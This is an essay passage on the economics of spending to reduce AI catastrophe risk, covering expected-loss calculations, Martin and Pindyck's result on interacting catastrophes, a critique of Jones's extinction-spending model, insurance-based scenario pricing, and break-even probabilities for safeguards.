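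The calculation is more useful for a specific purchase. The larger stock of protective equipment considered earlier would cost about £80 million a year to replace. To justify that cost, the stock would have to save £7.8 billion in each pandemic if the yearly chance is 1.0%, or £1.4 billion if the chance is 5.6%. Higher prices added around £10 billion to costs in 2020, so the stock looks like a good purchase at the higher probability. At the lower one, it would have to avoid nearly four-fifths of those extra costs, or save lives as well.

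### The same calculation for AI

A 10% chance of an AI catastrophe over five years, or 2.1% a year, is in line with the survey of specialists. The survey's financial threshold for a catastrophe is $100 billion, and at that level of damage the expected annual loss is about $2.1 billion worldwide. A measure that reduced this expected loss by a tenth would be worth about $210 million a year.

Some insurers have estimated a similar loss. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (2026) describes a report that the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. The report puts the direct damage from an AI catastrophe at around $100 billion. The wider damage could reach trillions if insurers withdrew cover and businesses stopped adopting AI. The company has a commercial interest in AI insurance, and some people in the industry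 consider such warnings a sales campaign.

Other estimates of the loss vary widely. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), Stephen Casper explains that he and other researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center count an AI-enabled terrorist attack as major if it causes more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Dario Amodei has warned that a swarm of AI agents could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage, which a security executive quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Leaders Are Privately Gaming Out What Happens* called "far-fetched".

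The table gives the expected annual loss worldwide for different inputs.

| Chance over five years | $1bn loss | $100bn loss | $1tn loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $0.2m | $20m | $200m |
| 1% | $2m | $200m | $2bn |
| 10% | $21m | $2.1bn | $21bn |
| 20% | $44m | $4.4bn | $44bn |

The largest figure is more than 200,000 times the smallest. Some combinations are more plausible than others, since small disasters are usually more likely than large ones, but even the figures in the middle of the table aren't enough to set a budget.

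These figures also leave out deaths. If a life is valued at $10 million, roughly the figure American agencies use in safety decisions, a million deaths are a loss of $10 trillion. At the same 10% chance, the expected annual loss is about $209 billion.

### Who else benefits and who else pays

Britain's share of the $2.1 billion, in proportion to its economy, is about $63 million a year. A measure that removed a tenth of the danger everywhere would be worth about $6 million a year to Britain. If the measure cost $100 million a year, a finance minister in Britain or any other country who counted only national losses would refuse to pay for it, although the world would gain about twice the cost. Countries therefore have a good reason to share the bill for work such as testing models, because one country's results can protect all the others.

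An AI developer worth $50 billion can't lose more than $50 billion, so its owners have a financial reason to care about only half the damage from a $100 billion disaster.

Insurance could make a company pay in advance for the risk it creates, but very little cover is for sale. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that Munich Re, a large reinsurer, covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. Covering a $100 billion loss would take 2,000 such policies. National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question* reports that Anthropic, before it sold shares to the public, told investors that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

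Governments would probably pay for much of the damage from a very large disaster, whether or not they had planned to. That strengthens the case for public spending on protection, but also for making developers pay, because a company that expects a bailout has less reason to be careful.

### When a country faces several catastrophes

*Averting Catastrophes* (Martin and Pindyck, 2015) shows that judging catastrophes one at a time can give the wrong answer even when every cost and benefit is known. The argument depends on people finding it harder to give up more income when they have already given up a lot.

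In the simplest example, two catastrophes would each halve consumption at a known future date. People would give up 40% of their consumption, now and at that date, to prevent either one alone. But they would give up only 60% to prevent both, although the separate amounts add up to 80%.

Suppose preventing each of two catastrophes costs 35% of consumption. Each project passes a cost-benefit test on its own, because people would give up 40% of consumption to prevent either catastrophe. But once they have paid to prevent the first, they would give up only 33% of what remains to prevent the second, which is less than it costs. They do best by preventing one catastrophe and accepting the other.

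Starting at the top of a ranking and working down can fail too. In another of their examples, people would give up half of consumption to prevent the first of three catastrophes, and preventing it would cost a third of consumption. They would give up three-eighths to prevent either of the other two, each of which would cost a fifth to prevent. If the country could prevent only one catastrophe, it should choose the first. If it can prevent more than one, the best plan is to prevent the second and third but not the first.

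Martin and Pindyck summarise the general rule as "benefits add, costs multiply". They convert each project's benefit and cost into changes in welfare, *B* and *K*, and choose the set of projects with the highest value of:

(1 + the sum of the *B*s) ÷ (the product of the (1 + *K*)s)

In the three-catastrophe example, *B* is 1 and *K* is 0.5 for the first project, and *B* is 0.6 and *K* is 0.25 for each of the others. The first project alone scores 1.33, all three score 1.37, and the second and third together score 1.41.

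A catastrophe can also be more worth preventing when there are other dangers. In the simplest example, people would give up 40% to prevent one of the two catastrophes, but only 33% if the other did not exist. The second catastrophe would leave them poorer, so they have more to gain from keeping the income that the first would destroy.

Some of these results depend on how quickly extra income loses value as people get richer. Under the common assumption that a 10% rise in income is worth the same to rich and poor people, the ordinary test still works and each catastrophe can be assessed separately.

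The ordinary test is also adequate when the projects are small and few. Even the £2.1 billion a year from the pandemic example is less than 0.1% of Britain's national income, so a British official can reasonably assess a stockpile or a testing programme by itself. The interactions start to matter if somebody proposes spending several percent of national income on AI.

### Jones on AI and human extinction

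In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, the economist Jones (2025) bases his proposal on a value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year of American GDP per head. If the danger comes within 10 to 20 years, removing it completely would be worth 5–10% of income each year until then. His argument relies on the danger to people already alive, not on the value of future generations.

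In Jones's model, a typical person divides income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which occurs or doesn't occur at the end of a period of several years. The person spends until the consumption lost today is worth as much as the extra chance of a future. The best share of income to spend, *s*, satisfies:

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. In a cautious example from Jones, an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life worth 180 years of consumption justify spending about 1.8% of GDP.

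In the full model's main case, the risk is 1% over ten years, money can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones finds that the best plan is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade. The figure falls to 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and rises to 29.5% if people also care about a future population the size of today's.

Because nobody knows the right inputs, Jones also ran the model 10 million times with values drawn at random, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, usually because the risk was small or money did little to reduce it.

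However, the 15.8% result fails a simple cost-benefit check. Over ten years, that spending would cost each person about 1.6 years of income, or $134,000 at the American average. It would lower the chance of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, which is worth about $33,000 per person at $10 million per life.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units in the March 2025 version of the paper. Jones measures income and spending in ten-year periods, but he values a life at 180 years of consumption without converting this to 18 ten-year periods. With the conversion, his main case justifies no spending. The 15.8% figure then applies to a 10% risk of extinction, and the 8.3% figure applies to a 5% risk.

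Many specialists still take those risks seriously. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question, though the survey didn't ask specifically about the next ten years. A very large budget may therefore be right for someone who accepts those estimates and thinks spending reduces the risk as effectively as Jones assumes. The case is much weaker for someone who puts the risk at 1%. In the published chapter, Jones still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most of the scenarios he considered.

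Jones compares the problem with Covid-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a disease that killed about 0.3% of those it threatened. He accepts that the analogy is limited, because the pandemic was short and nobody established that 4% was the right amount. Much of that loss also came from people staying at home, which wouldn't reduce the danger from AI, so a government needs specific measures to fund.

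One percent of British GDP is about £30 billion a year, roughly 65 times the AI security package of October 2026. The government probably couldn't usefully spend that much at present, because so few people can test advanced models. Jones himself told Gilson (2026) that he couldn't say exactly what the right number is.

### Pricing disasters that have not happened

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter, with Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, makes a much cheaper proposal in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (2026). The American government would ask insurers each year what a hypothetical AI catastrophe would cost.

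The Treasury already does this for terrorism. After the September 2001 attacks, Congress created a programme under which the government shares very large terrorism losses with insurers. Since 2016, the Treasury has run an annual exercise called a data call. It describes an attack in detail, including the exact location, and insurers estimate the losses and how much they and the government would each have to pay. All but the smallest insurers have had to take part since 2017, and more than 90% respond.

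In the 2026 scenario, terrorists explode a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider for up to a week. An earlier exercise estimated that an attack on nuclear power plants would cause more than $240 billion in losses. The government spends $4–7 million a year running the whole terrorism insurance programme.

For AI, the same exercise would mainly improve the loss estimate. At an expected annual loss of $2.1 billion, a $7 million programme would pay for itself if better information reduced that loss by about a third of one percent. Even the written scenarios might be useful, because officials and hospital managers could use them to find weaknesses they can fix now.

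An estimate of the loss from a catastrophe doesn't give its probability. *Dark Speculation*, an earlier paper by Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), proposes that one team write detailed catastrophe scenarios and a separate team of underwriters estimate the probability and loss for each. Both teams would repeat the exercise regularly. Keeping them apart matters because people who have spent months imagining a disaster may come to think it more likely than it is. Over time, the teams would imagine more of the possible catastrophes and put at least a rough price on them.

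Insurers would have trouble estimating some of the numbers. They usually work from past losses, and CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* recommends a federal database of AI incidents because data on the frequency and size of losses is missing. One flaw in a popular model could also affect thousands of customers on the same day. RAND's *The Insurability of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies five ways AI could cause losses to build up across types of insurance.

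Carpenter and colleagues accept that an AI catastrophe, unlike a scenario about a few buildings in Virginia, might be global and set off others. They reply that many of the consequences, such as a cloud failure, would be familiar whatever caused them, and that people also thought terrorism was uninsurable in 2001. Their reply is persuasive for cyberattacks and at least part of a biological attack. Insurers have much less to offer on loss of control, where much of the harm might fall outside any policy and one scenario a year would cover few of the possibilities.

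### Invented probabilities

Many people object that a probability for an AI catastrophe is just a guess. *You can't trade your way through the AI apocalypse*, an article in Hindustan Times, makes this point using the standard distinction in economics between risk, where people can quantify the probabilities, and uncertainty, where they can't. It argues that the threats from AI are too new and poorly understood to quantify. Carpenter and Ezell go further and argue that nobody can even list all the events that would need a probability.

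This is a strong objection to presenting $2.1 billion as a measurement. It is weaker against using the formula, because a planner can turn it around and calculate how likely the event must be for a measure to be worth buying:

break-even probability = yearly cost ÷ (*r* × *L*)

Suppose a measure costs $100 million a year and would reduce a $100 billion loss by a tenth. It breaks even if the chance of that loss is 1% a year, or about 5% over five years. Officials then only have to decide whether the chance is above or below that level. If they can't agree, they can look for cheaper measures. Someone who thinks the chance is only 1% over five years should still be willing to pay up to $20 million a year for the same protection.

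A government that won't estimate the yearly chance of a catastrophe still has to decide whether to fund the $100 million measure. If it rejects the measure, it is acting as though the chance were below 1%, or as though the measure would do less than its supporters claim. Writing down the assumption would let other people dispute it.

As with risk scores, departments may be tempted to skew the inputs, so someone outside the department should choose them, and the government should publish the whole range along with the answer.

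### Measures that may not work

Uncertainty about how well a safeguard would work can matter as much as uncertainty about the probability of an AI disaster, since the safeguard's value is proportional to both its effectiveness and that probability. Uncertainty about effectiveness is also easier to overlook, because people argue about it far less.

Casper says that developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the company's systems, have good tools against misuse, such as filters and user monitoring. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are much harder to protect. Suppose open models account for 70% of the expected loss. A safeguard that stops 90% of misuse of closed models then removes at most 27% of the total, and less if attackers switch to open models. A company's excellent test result could therefore greatly overstate how much the safeguard protects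 the public.

When effectiveness is this uncertain, it often makes sense to pay for a trial first. Suppose a measure costs $200 million a year and is equally likely to prevent $500 million of losses a year or none. Buying it without a trial gives an expected net gain of $50 million in the first year. A reliable $10 million trial would let the government buy the measure only if it works, which raises the expected net gain to $140 million. The trial is worth the money unless the danger arrives before it finishes.

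### Capacity that serves many risks

The formula so far covers one risk, but the UK Government keeps national stockpiles and expert response teams for use in many emergencies. To value them properly, a planner has to add up the losses they would avoid across all the risks on the register.

Suppose backup equipment costs £30 million a year and would reduce the losses from several emergencies by 1% each. If the expected annual losses are £2 billion for power failures, £1.5 billion for floods and £0.5 billion for AI-enabled cyberattacks, the equipment would save £20 million, £15 million and £5 million a year. The total saving of £40 million makes it worth buying, but each risk's owner would turn it down if they counted only the saving on their own risk.

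AI risk might justify only a small part of this equipment's cost and still determine whether it is worth buying. If the equipment were worth only £27 million in the first two emergencies, the £5 million from cyberattacks would make the purchase worthwhile. A government would miss such purchases if it gave AI a separate budget and required every item in it to be worth its cost for AI risks alone.

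The opposite mistake is to count the same equipment several times. If three departments each assume they can call on the same 200 generators, each will think it is ready for its own emergency. During a cyberattack that cuts the power in a flooded city, the three departments would share 200 generators instead of having 600.
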